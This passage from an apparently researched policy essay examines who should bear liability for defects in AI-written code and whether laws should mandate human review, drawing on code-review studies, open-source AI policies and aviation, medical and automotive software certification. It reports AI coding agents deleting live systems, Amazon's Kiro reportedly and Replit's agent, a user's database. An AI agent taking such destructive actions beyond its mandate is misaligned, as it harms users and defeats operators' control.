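Case B gives the opposite result. Perhaps 20 of the 5,000 firms make software for radiators, and the right temperature limit depends on the building and the people who live in it. The model's developer would have to anticipate uses as varied as radiators, ovens, lifts and insulin pumps, while the firm only needs to check the temperature with a thermometer. The firm is clearly the cheapest cost avoider, even though the agent chose the limit.

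Fixing the model also does not correct code it has already written. The 1,300 flawed pages remain flawed until each firm corrects its own, so only the deployer can remove the danger from existing apps. But the model's developer may be the only one who knows that the mistake is widespread. A duty to warn customers about a known pattern would be a small burden on the developer.

A party's ability to pay for losses is separate from its ability to prevent them cheaply. A large model developer can compensate victims when a twelve-person firm cannot, but it would also receive all the claims at once, which Lyons describes as hard to insure. A developer that had to pay for every defect would either forbid risky uses or raise its prices for everybody, including people who make harmless websites. OpenAI already states that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating illness. Some deployers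 download and run free models, so they may have no contract with the developer, and the developer may have no fees to cover the losses.

The best division, then, is probably for the deployer to compensate the victim and recover part of the money from the provider if the model or tool repeats the defect across customers and the provider could have found it by testing. The tenants in case A could sue the firm, whose name they know, and the firm could claim a share from the provider. In case B the deployer could usually claim nothing. Deployers would still have a reason to check their own products, and providers would have a reason to fix common mistakes. Capping the provider's liability at a few months' fees would defeat this arrangement, so lawmakers would have to limit such caps for this kind of defect.

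The evidence about repeated mistakes is the weak point because it comes from the small, selected set of cases that Deng and colleagues tested. If security instructions worked much less well in ordinary projects, or caused new faults, the developer would lose its advantage in the table. The deployer would also have to show that a mistake was common, though the provider holds most of the records.

### Laws that would move the loss

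Some courts and lawmakers are already less willing to accept the argument that users should have checked the AI's output. The security expert Schneier (2026) reports in *AI and Liability* that a German court held Google liable in June 2026 for the AI summaries above its search results. The court rejected the arguments that users could check the answers themselves and that they generally know not to trust AI blindly. It called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities."

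Calabresi's reasoning supports that result. According to Schneier, tests earlier in the year found mistakes in about 10% of Google's search summaries, and people make more than five trillion Google searches a year. If every search produced a summary, roughly 16,000 summaries a second would contain mistakes. Google can reduce that number far more cheaply than its users can check each answer.

The ruling is less helpful to a deployer that wants to blame its model developer. Google published the summaries itself, to members of the public who had not agreed to check them, whereas a software firm agrees by contract to check an agent's code, owns the code and releases it under its own name. The firm is therefore in Google's position, and it could not defend itself by arguing that the tenant should have measured the radiator before touching it. Schneier says the law should treat AI agents as agents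 of whoever deploys them, so that a company is responsible for them as it is for its human staff.

In the United States, several proposals would put more of the loss on developers. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue the developer over a defective design or a missing warning. Deployers would be liable mainly for substantially changing the system or deliberately misusing it. The bill would also stop developers from using their contracts with deployers to waive or unreasonably limit this liability, which could make caps like those of Anthropic and Anysphere unenforceable.

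The bill is aimed mainly at chatbots that harm children, and it does not fit the heating app well. The tenant would have to show that the coding agent was defective and that the defect caused the burn, much as a claimant would under the European directive. The firm used the agent as intended, so the tenant's claim against the firm would probably still depend on state law.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, according to "The strongest AI bills yet" in the AI policy publication Transformer (December 2026). That could cover an agent that breaks into another company's computers when it is supposed to be fixing a bug. It is much less clear whether the act would cover an agent that writes the wrong number into a program that a firm then releases. In the Replit incident, the person who suffered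 the loss was the agent's own user, who might not count as a third party.

In September 2026, a bipartisan group of senators called for civil and criminal liability for both the makers and the users of advanced models when somebody misuses them. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that the senators wanted to give companies more reason to prevent cyberattacks by rogue agents. A rule about misuse would not cover any of the three heating cases, because everybody in them used the agent for the purpose its provider sold it for.

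## Requiring a person to review the code

Under liability alone, the deployer decides whether anyone reads its code. A law could instead require a qualified person to read AI-written changes before the deployer releases them. The value of such a law depends on how many defects reviewers find and how fast they can read. Both factors make a better case for checking a few dangerous parts closely than for reading everything.

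### What a review law would have to specify

If a law said only that "a person" must review AI-written code, the heating firm could comply by having the developer who instructed the agent skim the agent's summary. Lawmakers who want more than that have to choose a position between the two columns below.

| | Lenient rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Changes covered | First release and major new features | Every merge, including corrections |
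| Reviewer's qualifications | Any employee | Relevant training or a licence |
| Independence | The developer who instructed the agent | Someone outside the team or the firm |
| What the reviewer does | Reads the summary and the test results | Reads every changed line, the instructions and the tests |
| Record | Name and date | Also the exact version, the time spent and the defects found |
| Who answers for a bad approval | The firm | The firm and the reviewer personally |

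A twelve-person firm could not afford everything in the right-hand column. Even a strict law can require review by the wrong person. In case B, a security specialist might see nothing odd in the line that sets the radiator limit at 80 degrees, while a heating engineer who cannot program would object on hearing the number. In case C, the danger came from a script that ran once against the live database, so a rule about "the app's code" might not cover it.

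Independent review matters because people tend to overlook the same thing twice. A developer who forgot to tell the agent that tenants may see only their own bills will probably not notice that the finished page lacks this rule, but a colleague might. Aviation regulators already expect independent checks on the most critical flight software, but a small firm may have only one person who understands its billing system.

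Nobody can enforce a review requirement without a record of the review. If the hosting platform's log shows that someone approved 3,000 lines four minutes after opening them, that is good evidence that the reviewer did not read them. An inspector or the burned tenant's lawyer could use that log. The log is much weaker evidence against a reviewer who leaves the page open all afternoon while thinking about something else.

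### How many defects reviewers find

Michael Fagan of IBM published the first systematic method of code review in 1976. A trained moderator led a small team, including the program's designer, its coder and a tester, through the code with a written checklist. The code could not move to the next stage until the moderator had verified the corrections. According to a history of the practice by Kamalı and colleagues, these inspections found most errors before testing began, and in some cases up to 80% of them. Fagan found that looser group readings, which he called walkthroughs, were less efficient.

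Later researchers doubted that the team had to meet. Votta found that inspectors spotted most defects while preparing alone, and Johnson and Tjahjono found no significant difference in detection between inspections with and without a meeting. A law could therefore leave out the meeting, but it would need a way to ensure that reviewers read the code on their own, which is the step a busy reviewer can most easily skip.

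We can infer little from Fagan's 80% about a modern pull request, which one colleague may read without a checklist. A 2013 experiment by Edmundson and colleagues, *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, is closer to what a security reviewer does today. They hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. Nobody found all seven, and the more experienced developers were not reliably better at finding them. The result is only suggestive because the sample was small and the study used one application, but it is a reason for lawmakers to be wary of defining a qualified reviewer by years of experience.

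In 2006 SmartBear, which sells code-review software, published a study of 2,500 reviews at the network equipment maker Cisco. Reviewers who read fewer than 400 lines an hour found more defects per line than average, while those who read more than 450 did worse than average in 87% of cases. Some of the fast readers may have had easier code, so the study does not prove that slowing down would have helped them. Still, 400 lines an hour is a sensible upper limit for planning.

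People also tend to trust code too much when AI helps them write it. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), Perry and colleagues gave 47 people programming tasks with security pitfalls. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than the others and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. They were checking their own work, which a lenient law would allow.

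A review by a second AI model can also mislead a person who reads it before reviewing the code. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2025), Tufano and colleagues recorded 29 experienced reviewers at work, some of whom started from an AI-written review. Those who did concentrated on the places the AI had pointed to and searched less elsewhere. They reported more minor problems than the reviewers without help, but did not report more of the serious ones, and they saved no time. Kamalı and colleagues think automated support may draw attention to the easier problems.

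The supply of good reviewers may also shrink. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the widest gap on questions about debugging, which is close to what a reviewer does. The experiment covered one short session, so it cannot show what happens over a career.

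None of these experiments measured how many defects a professional finds in a large change written by a current agent, which is the number a regulator would need most. Until someone measures it, a reasonable guess for planning is that a careful reviewer finds about half of the defects, not nearly all of them.

### How many reviewers it would take

If a company's agents produce 50,000 lines of code a week, reading them all at 400 lines an hour would take 125 hours, the full working week of about three reviewers. The company would need more than three, because few people can read code attentively for eight hours a day, and reviewers also have to write comments, wait for answers and recheck corrected code.

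| Assumption | Hours of reading a week | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 400 lines an hour, 40 hours of reading each | 125 | 3.1 |
| 400 lines an hour, 20 hours of reading each | 125 | 6.3 |
| 200 lines an hour, 20 hours of reading each | 250 | 12.5 |
| Two people read every line at 400 an hour, 20 hours each | 250 | 12.5 |

Review is no easier for the heating firm, although it is smaller. Its developers used to write 10,000 lines of code a month, which took 25 hours to read. With an agent, they release 40,000 lines a month, which take 100 hours to read. That is more than half of one person's working month in a firm of twelve people.

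A duty to read all the code would also make human work grow in proportion to AI output, because every additional 400 lines would require another hour of review, however good the models became.

Better models would make each hour of review less productive. If the heating firm's 40,000 lines contain 80 defects, a reviewer who finds half of them finds 40 in 100 hours, or one every two and a half hours. If the total drops to 20, the reviewer finds 10 in the same time, or one every ten hours. A reviewer who goes more than a working day without finding anything will find it hard to keep looking.

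The calculation somewhat overstates the burden, because many generated lines are tests or repetitive settings that people can read quickly. But a careful firm would want someone to read the tests, since the missing test was part of the problem in case A.

### Amazon's outages

Amazon's experience became the best-known argument for putting people back into the process, although the company disputes most of the story.

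In December 2025, part of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, failed for 13 hours after engineers used Kiro, the company's own coding agent. The Financial Times later reported that they had let Kiro resolve a problem unsupervised and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. The agent reportedly had an operator's permissions, and nobody else had to approve its actions. The newspaper also reported a second outage, involving Amazon's Q Developer tool, and quoted a senior AWS employee who called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable."

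In its reply, Amazon blamed user error, specifically a wrongly configured access role, and argued that any tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It called the report of the second event "entirely false". Amazon said the outage affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer asked about it. Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding*, by contrast, describes Kiro as taking down AWS. Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted anything. It announced new safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

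The events of March 2026 were larger. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that Amazon's shopping site had four severe incidents in a week, and that during one of them customers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for six hours. Rogelberg (2026) wrote in *‘Proceed with caution’* that the outage tracker Downdetector received more than 22,000 reports, and that Amazon at first attributed the failure to "a software code deployment".

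Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president for the site's technology, devoted part of a regular weekly meeting to the incidents. An internal document for the meeting listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as one factor in a run of incidents since the third quarter of 2025. Somebody deleted that reference before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which saw both versions. CNBC, which also obtained internal documents, reported that Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop.

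The Financial Times then reported that Amazon would require junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted change, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* covered another reported measure, the 90-day reset.

Amazon denied introducing any new approval requirement for engineers who use AI. It said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Although its own account includes this advice, Amazon describes the cause as "unrelated to AI" and faults its systems for letting one team's error spread so far. It also points out that the Financial Times corrected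 some of the newspaper's first claims.

Outsiders know only that a newspaper reported the approval rule, citing internal documents, and that the company denies it. Some later commentary, such as Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, nonetheless treats the rule as established fact.

Such a rule would have taken a great deal of senior engineers' time. If one senior engineer approves the work of six juniors who each submit 2,000 AI-assisted lines a week, reading it properly takes 30 hours a week.

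On the facts Amazon accepts, reading AI-written code would have prevented none of these outages. A reviewer of the March change might have caught the mistake, but only by checking the engineer's reasoning against the real system. If the newspaper is right about Kiro, the agent did its damage by acting on a live system, as Replit's agent did when it deleted Jason Lemkin's database. A second person who had to approve that action could have refused. The Amazon case therefore supports limiting what agents may do and requiring approval for dangerous commands much more strongly than it supports reading every line. A law that defined review as reading code would not cover agents' actions on live systems.

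### What open-source projects ask of contributors

Volunteers who run open-source projects had to deal early with strangers sending them AI code that the senders had not read. LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers (programs that translate code into processor instructions), adopted a policy after a rise in what it calls nuisance contributions during 2025. Contributors may use any tool, provided there is "a human in the loop". They must read and review everything an AI model wrote before asking anyone else to look at it, and they must be able to answer questions about it. They count as its authors and are fully accountable for it. They should also label contributions with substantial AI-generated content.

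The policy bans agents that act in the project's online spaces without human approval, as well as review tools that post comments nobody has checked. It also forbids using AI on tasks set aside for beginners, because those tasks are meant to teach. The maintainers are mainly concerned about their own time. They call a contribution "extractive" if reviewing it takes more effort than the contribution is worth to the project, and they can close the discussion if the contributor does not improve the contribution.

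The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that maintains tools such as Privacy Badger, has similar requirements. Contributors must disclose their use of AI, understand, review and test all of their code, and write the descriptions and comments themselves. EFF gives low priority to pull requests of more than about 400 lines, which it considers too large for one person to review in a reasonable time. At that size, the 50,000 lines in the example above would make 125 pull requests a week. EFF finds AI-written code "exhausting to review", especially for small teams, but considers a complete ban impractical to enforce. The *LLM Policy* of NLnet Labs, which develops software for internet infrastructure, goes further and requires a human author for all code.

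Every contribution to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, carries a "Signed-off-by" line in which the contributor certifies the right to submit the code. Under the kernel's *AI Coding Assistants*, AI agents must not add that line, because only a human can legally make the certification. The person who signs must review all the AI-generated code and takes full responsibility for the contribution.

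The kernel's rules also used to require contributors to disclose AI use with an "Assisted-by" tag that named the model. In July 2026 the kernel developer Jeff Layton proposed dropping the tag because many people did not use it and nobody knew what the information was for. Pinchart (2026) replied on the mailing list that another kernel document still asked contributors to disclose their use of AI tools. Corbet (2026), who maintains the documentation, said that at least one maintainer was removing the tags. The developer Vlastimil Babka thought the project could not enforce the rule, since contributors can deny using AI and nobody can prove otherwise.

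By October, only about 10% of 18,533 commits to a new Linux kernel version had the AI tag, though developers believed AI use was much wider, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, argued in the debate over the tag that developers should understand their code whatever tools they used. The maintainers decided to drop the tag, Posch reported in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026), and the project's current guidance no longer mentions it.

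The duty to review AI-generated code remains, but the records no longer show which code it applies to. A legal duty limited to AI-written code would have the same weakness, and a firm would have a financial reason not to disclose that AI wrote its code.

These rules also work alongside an independent second review that a commercial deployer lacks. After the contributor reads the code, a maintainer reads it again and may refuse it. The maintainer often does not know the contributor and has no stake in the change. At the heating firm, the second reviewer would work for the same boss as the first and want the same release date.

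### The engineer's seal

American states have an older model of approval for buildings and bridges. They license professional engineers, who put a personal seal on the drawings. An engineer may generally seal only work they did or closely directed, and can lose their licence for sealing carelessly. This risk gives the engineer a strong reason to refuse approval even if an employer threatens to replace them, because the employer cannot restore a lost licence.

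Applying this to software creates a conflict between sealing and independent review. The seal requires control over the work, so the natural person to seal AI-written code is the developer who directed the agent. That developer is too close to the work to review it independently, but an outside reviewer who signs finished code without having influenced its design is doing something close to "plan stamping", which engineering boards punish. A law could require both people, at twice the cost, but it should not require one person to fill both roles.

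An engineer's seal also does not guarantee that anyone has checked the work. In 1981 two suspended walkways in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City collapsed and killed 114 people. The steel fabricator had changed how the rods held up the walkways, which doubled the load on a critical connection. The fabricator's drawings carried the engineers' stamp, but nobody at the engineering firm had calculated whether the changed connection would hold. Missouri revoked the licences of two engineers. Licensing allowed the state to identify and punish the people responsible, but it had not ensured that they checked the design.

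If a law required a seal next year, there would also be hardly any licensed software engineers to apply it. The national council that writes American engineering exams introduced a software exam in 2013 and dropped it in 2019. Only 81 people took it in its first five sittings. A licence created quickly to fill the gap might certify little more than the ability to pass an exam.

### When approval becomes a formality

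The most serious objection to mandated review is that reviewers will approve code without reading it properly. New Relic's survey suggests that many teams already ship AI-generated code without reading every line. A legal duty would require those teams to sign off on the code without giving them more time to read it, and their approvals might look the same whether or not anyone had read it.

Approval without a real review can be worse than no approval, because customers and managers may relax other precautions if they think somebody has checked the code. The reviewer may also be blamed for a process that nobody could have controlled in the time available. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in that position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A law that made the heating firm's reviewer personally liable for 40,000 lines a month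 would put the reviewer in that position.

One response is to require less review and make sure that it happens. On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot that lets an AI from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, according to "Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions" in Becker's Hospital Review (October 2026). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the AI has made them for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

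If the AI makes no mistakes with the first 100 patients, one can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3%. After 500 patients without a mistake, that limit falls to about 0.6%. If the physicians notice only half of the mistakes, the limits double to about 6% and 1.2%. The weekly sample then serves mainly to show whether the AI is getting worse.

A regulator could require a person to review every change a firm makes to its code until the firm has a good record, and then only a random selection. Developers would still have a reason to be careful with every change because they would not know which ones the reviewer would pick. The reviewer would also have more time to read each selected change carefully.

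But prescriptions for acne resemble one another far more than code changes do. Nolla's AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin, so the first 100 cases are good evidence about the next. A hundred harmless changes to the heating app's menus are poor evidence about a script that moves the billing records. If the provider replaces the model, the count should start again. A sample of one change in ten will also miss nine out of ten faulty ones, which is tolerable when the fault is a confusing menu but not when it is a wrong radiator limit.

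Reviewers should therefore select software changes by risk as well as by sampling. Wharton's article recommends senior review for AI-assisted changes that affect revenue, legal compliance or customers' experience, but at most companies nearly every change does. For the heating app, a narrower list would include changes to code that accesses tenants' data, controls radiator temperatures, handles payments or deletes records.

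Suppose these parts make up a tenth of the firm's 40,000 lines a month but contain six of its eight serious defects, and that each reader finds half the defects in the code they read.

| Plan | Hours a month | Serious defects found, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| One person reads everything | 100 | 4 |
| One person reads the sensitive tenth | 10 | 3 |
| Two people each read the sensitive tenth | 20 | 4.5 |
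| The same, plus one person reads a random 5% of the rest | 24.5 | about 4.5 |

Having two people review the sensitive tenth of the code finds more defects than having one person review all of it, and takes a fifth of the time. These figures are invented, and the second reviewer would probably help less in practice, because people tend to miss the same difficult defects. Reviewing a random 5% of the code that the firm labelled harmless finds almost no additional defects, but it tests the labelling, which is wrong if serious defects keep turning up in that code.

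The plan's weak point is how code gets labeled as sensitive. If the sensitive tenth held only three of the eight defects, the two readers would find about two, and reading everything would be better. Firms would be tempted to label too little code as sensitive. Agents that label their own changes would have the same blind spots as agents that write their own tests. A regulator could reduce both problems by listing the sensitive functions itself, at least for software that controls physical equipment or holds personal data.

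The regulator could also check whether reviewers are paying attention. Airport X-ray machines sometimes insert a false image of a weapon into a bag to see whether the operator notices. Similarly, a firm could plant known defects in a few changes, on a copy that it never releases, and record how many its reviewers find. If reviewers miss most of them, their signature on a real change is weak evidence that the code is sound, however long they spent on it. A law could then require a minimum detection rate for the sensitive parts, instead of a set number of review hours or a particular job title, and let each firm decide how to reach it.

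## How aviation, medical devices and cars certify software

Aircraft makers, medical device companies and carmakers have had to show for decades that their software is safe. Their experience is the best available evidence of what mandated review costs and what it prevents. Engineers in all three industries work out how much harm a software failure could do and gather more safety evidence for the more dangerous software, rather than relying mainly on someone reading the code.

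### The Therac-25 accidents

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) sold the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with electron or X-ray beams. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave six patients massive overdoses, and at least three died. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), by Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, reconstructs what happened.

One programmer had written the software over several years, reusing code from an earlier machine. AECL relied on it to prevent dangerous beams and left out some of the hardware that had done this in the previous model, the Therac-20. In two accidents in Texas in 1986, an operator typed X (for X-rays) instead of E (for electrons) and corrected the letter within eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets. The screen showed the correction, but part of the machine kept the X-ray setting,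 so the machine fired a far stronger beam with nothing in its path to spread it. The first patient should have received 180 rads and probably received between 16,500 and 25,000. The Therac-20's software contained the same mistake, but its hardware stopped the beam, so the mistake only blew fuses.

AECL's 1983 safety analysis of its Therac-25 radiation therapy machine left out programming errors, yet put the chance of the computer choosing the wrong mode at four in a billion. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let AECL sell the machine because it resembled older ones, and did not examine the software. In 1990 Congress gave the FDA power over how companies design devices, and the FDA's 1996 quality rules required companies to validate their software. Today's standards require most of what AECL omitted, including a hazard analysis that covers the software, tests of its separate parts,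 and a check by someone other than the programmer.

### Software levels on aircraft

DO-178C is the main standard for software on civil aircraft. The American standards body RTCA published it in December 2011 with its European counterpart, EUROCAE. The standard is voluntary, but nearly every maker chooses it. *AMC 20-115D* (2017), guidance from the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, describes it as an acceptable way to show that software is safe, and a company that prefers another way has to prove that it is equally safe. The FAA, the American regulator, takes the same position, but a company that chooses the standard must follow every part that applies.

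The standard sorts software into five levels by the worst outcome a failure could cause. Each level has a number of objectives that the company must have evidence of meeting, for example that the code does what the design describes. For some objectives, someone other than the person who did the work must check it.

| Level | Worst result of a failure | Objectives | Of these, with an independent checker |
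|---|---|---|---|
| A | Deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Serious or fatal injuries to some of those aboard | 69 | 18 |
| C | Much more work for the crew, perhaps minor injuries | 62 | 5 |
| D | Inconvenience, such as a change of route | 26 | 2 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

The number of objectives rises most between D and C. Above C it hardly grows, and the extra effort goes mostly into independent checking.

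Regulators expect catastrophic failures to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours, and nobody can show that by testing. After n trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n (Tan 2026, *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*). Showing a rate of one in a billion would therefore take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one aircraft. This is why DO-178C regulates how people build and check the software instead of setting a failure rate for it.

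### Tracing, test coverage and independence

Under DO-178C, the company records which requirement each piece of code serves and which test checks that requirement. Anyone can then use these records to find requirements that still lack code or a test, and code that needs an explanation because it serves no requirement.

If the heating firm had worked this way, a requirement in case A that tenants see only their own bills would have been listed with no matching code or test, which would have revealed the gap before anyone read the code. In case B, the agent's limit of 80 degrees would have conflicted with a requirement of 50. If no requirement had given a figure, the 80 would have been what DO-178C calls a derived requirement, one that the developers decided on themselves. The standard obliges them to report derived requirements to the people who assess the safety of the whole system, and a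 heating engineer among them would have objected.

Tracing works only if somebody has written down the requirement, and Deng and colleagues found in their audit that users often leave protections out of their requests. If the list of requirements is incomplete, tracing can produce complete-looking evidence for an unsafe program.

Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests have run. Suppose the app opens a valve if the tenant is at home and the room is cold, or if there is a risk of frost.

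| Test | Tenant at home | Room cold | Frost risk | Valve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Opens |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | Stays shut |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Stays shut |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Opens |

At level C, the tests must run every statement, and test 1 alone does that. At level B, they must also produce both outcomes of the decision, so the company needs tests 1 and 2. At level A, the tests must also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Tests 1 and 2 show it for the tenant's presence, tests 1 and 3 for the cold, and tests 3 and 4 for the frost. Engineers call this modified condition/decision coverage. It needs at least one more test than there are conditions, so a decision with ten conditions needs at least 11 tests, while trying every combination would take 1,024.

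The tests have to come from the requirements. If every requirement has tests and some code has still never run, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code does something nobody wanted. That makes coverage a useful check on agents, which often add features nobody requested. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) reports measuring coverage on drone software to level B, including tool-generated code. But coverage cannot detect missing code. The tests for the bills page in case A could have run every line without revealing the missing access check.

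When an agent writes the code, how the independence requirement applies depends on who counts as the author. If it is the developer who instructed the agent, as under LLVM's policy, then someone else has to do the checking for 30 of the 71 objectives at level A. The standard also accepts a tool in place of that second person if the tool checks as well as a person would.

### When a company may trust a tool

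DO-178C requires a company to check a tool's output or qualify the tool. Qualifying a tool means producing evidence that the company can trust it enough to skip some checks on its output. A companion document, DO-330, explains how to qualify a tool. AdaCore, which sells programming tools for safety-critical software, describes DO-330 as not specific to any industry, since each industry sets its own criteria for which tool qualification level (TQL) a tool needs. For aircraft, the TQL depends on the software's level and on what the tool does. TQL-1 is the most demanding.

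| What the tool does | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces code that flies, and could put an error into it | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Checks software, and its result also justifies skipping some other step | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Checks software, and could miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Some code generators have qualified at the top level. One is Ansys's KCG, which turns engineers' diagrams into C code. It always produces the same code from the same diagram, and Ansys could specify in advance how it should translate each symbol. Its customers can therefore skip much of the review of the resulting code.

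Most compilers have no such qualification. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) lists compilers and code generators among the tools that can introduce errors. Aircraft makers still use them because they test the compiled program, which also checks the compiler's output. Using an unqualified tool and testing what it produces is the obvious model for AI.

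### Qualifying a code-generating model

A company that wanted to use a model's code unchecked in level A software would have to qualify the model to TQL-1, which is almost as demanding as level A itself. The company would need a document stating what the tool does with every kind of input. Ansys can write one because its tool accepts a fixed set of symbols, but a code-generating model accepts any sentence. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a tool that uses mathematics to find errors in programs, also lists as requirements a verification plan, a process for reporting faults, and controls to ensure that developers use only the qualified version.

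According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), a company can reuse a qualified tool without further work only if the version, operating environment, requirements, supporting documents and qualification level are all unchanged. Each ESBMC release that changes the tool's abilities may need a new qualification, according to ESBMC's survey. ESBMC changes far less than a commercial AI model, and a company that uses a model over the internet may not know when the provider has replaced it.

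Olivier Charrier of Wind River, which makes operating systems for aircraft and other machines, told a workshop in June that AI's probabilistic results do not fit a process built on predictable tools. He also doubted that anyone could estimate how often an AI tool misses errors or raises false alarms. He concluded in *AI-Based Tooling* (Charrier, 2026) that a human must stay in the loop until the standard changes. A provider could freeze a model and its settings so that the same request always produced the same code, but Tan points out that repeatable output may still be wrong.

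Aircraft makers can already take the other route, which is to check the output. DO-178C does not require a human author, so they may use AI-written code if it meets all the objectives that apply to code written by people. This saves less work than it does in ordinary software. Suppose a level A project takes 100 person-months, including 15 to write the code and 50 to check it. If a model wrote all the code with no human effort, the project would still take 85. These figures are invented, but savings are limited in the same way in any project where checking takes more work than writing. A firm that wants larger savings has to automate the checking.

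An AI reviewer that could miss errors but not introduce them would need only TQL-5, the lightest tool qualification level, whatever the software controls. The company would have to state which kinds of defect the reviewer finds and show that it finds them, for example by testing it on planted defects. If the company also used the AI's verdict to skip other steps, the reviewer would need the stricter TQL-4 for level A and B software.

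An AI reviewer is also less independent of an AI author than it looks. Tan cites Kim and colleagues, who found substantially correlated errors across more than 350 language models. Errors were highly correlated among the larger and more accurate models, even those made by different companies. So if two models agree on a dangerous radiator limit, they may be making the same mistake.

Tan's own example instead checks the output against fixed rules. An AI wrote a program that defined the shape of part of an aircraft's wing, and the shape entered the analysis only after passing 23 automatic checks. Later stress calculations gave reassuring values, but there wasn't enough evidence that they were accurate, so an engineer had to decide. Passing the checks showed only that the shape met the rules people had written for it, a limit that tracing shares.

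### Medical devices

The international standard IEC 62304 sorts medical software into three classes. Software belongs in class A if a failure cannot injure anyone, class B if it could cause a minor injury, and class C if it could kill or seriously injure someone. Class A software needs written requirements and a test of the whole system. Class B adds a documented architecture and checks on each unit, and class C adds a detailed design for every unit.

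Since a 2015 amendment, companies have been able to count safeguards outside the software when they choose its class. Software that might send too strong a beam could fall into a lower class if a separate device would stop it, so companies have a reason to keep the kind of hardware AECL left out. The heating firm could apply the same idea by fitting each radiator with a mechanical valve that keeps it from exceeding 50 degrees. With those valves in place, the agent's error would have been only a nuisance, regardless of who wrote or reviewed the code.

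In the United States, a new FDA quality regulation took effect on 2 February 2026 and replaced most of the agency's own text with references to the international standard ISO 13485, according to Med Device Online's *Navigating The New Era Of Design Controls For SaMDs*. Inspectors may now examine companies' internal audits, which used to be exempt from routine inspection. The same column says that IEC 62304 specifies what evidence must exist, not how a company produces it, and that in May 2025 the FDA recognised guidance on developing medical software in short cycles. In February 2026 the FDA also revised its cybersecurity guidance to refer to ISO 13485's clauses on software validation and risk management, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

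None of these rules depends on who wrote the code. Innolitics, a consultancy that makes its money from FDA applications, argues from this in *How to Get Your AI-Generated, Vibe-Coded Medical Device FDA-Cleared* (2026) that AI-written software can reach the market. It says that the FDA sees the documents, the risk file and the test results but never the code. It disagrees with other consultants who say a company would have to throw away an AI-written prototype and start again.

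Its example is a team of cardiologists who used a model to write a program that detects early heart failure. Innolitics would write down what the program must do, analyse what happens if the program is wrong, and then build a "wrapper" of ordinary software around it. The wrapper would reject bad data, catch crashes and block results outside the expected range. Innolitics would also replace insecure third-party libraries and link every requirement to a test.

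The wrapper would not stop a wrong answer that falls within the expected range, such as a confident result of "healthy" for a patient whose heart is failing. Only clinical testing or a close reading of the algorithm could find that mistake, so the case for the method depends on how well the company tests the algorithm itself.

### Cars

Carmakers use ISO 26262, which assigns hazards integrity levels from A to D. Engineers add scores for how badly people could be hurt (1 to 3), how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter (1 to 4), and how hard the fault would be for drivers to control (1 to 3). A total of 10 means level D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A, while anything lower needs only ordinary quality control. A fault that slams on the brakes at motorway speed scores 10, because it could kill, motorway driving is common and few drivers could cope. If nearly every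 driver could cope, it would score 8.

ISO 26262 sorts software tools into three confidence levels. The company judges whether a fault in the tool could make the car unsafe and how likely later steps are to catch the fault. If the company is highly confident that they would, the tool gets level 1 and needs no qualification. With medium confidence the tool gets level 2, and otherwise level 3. When a tool used for the most dangerous functions needs qualification, the standard favours validating it or using one whose maker built it to a safety standard.

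A code-generating model could make a car unsafe, so its level depends on the checks that follow. Human review combined with tests for every requirement and automatic analysis might justify high confidence, but a single reviewer who finds half of the defects would not. The carmaker makes this judgement itself and has an interest in choosing level 1. Regulators are also less involved than in aviation, since American carmakers certify their own vehicles and no US law requires them to follow ISO 26262.

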